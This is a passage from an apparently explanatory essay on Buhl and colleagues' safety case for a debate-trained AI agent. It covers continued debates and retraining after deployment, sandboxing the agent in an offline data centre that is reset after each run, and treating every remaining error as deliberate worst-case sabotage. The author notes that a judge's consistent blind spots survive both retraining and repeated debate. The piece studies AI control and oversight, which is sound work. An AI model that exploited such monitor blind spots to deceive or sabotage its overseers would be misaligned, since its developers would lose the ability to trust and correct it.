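Buhl and colleagues' third claim is that the error rate stays low after deployment. They propose to keep running debates on the agent's answers and actions and to retrain it regularly, so that its incentives stay the same. In an amplified system, this would also expose subsystems to new kinds of subquestion. But the same judge would supply the reward, so continued training would preserve the judge's blind spots along with the good behaviour.

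For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues limit what an error can do. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues treat every remaining error as if the agent had chosen it to cause as much harm as possible. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument for safety along these lines.

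The finished paper would go through a fixed number of debates, and the company would use it only if it passed them all. Repeating the debate guards against random mistakes by the judge, but not against a mistake the judge makes every time.
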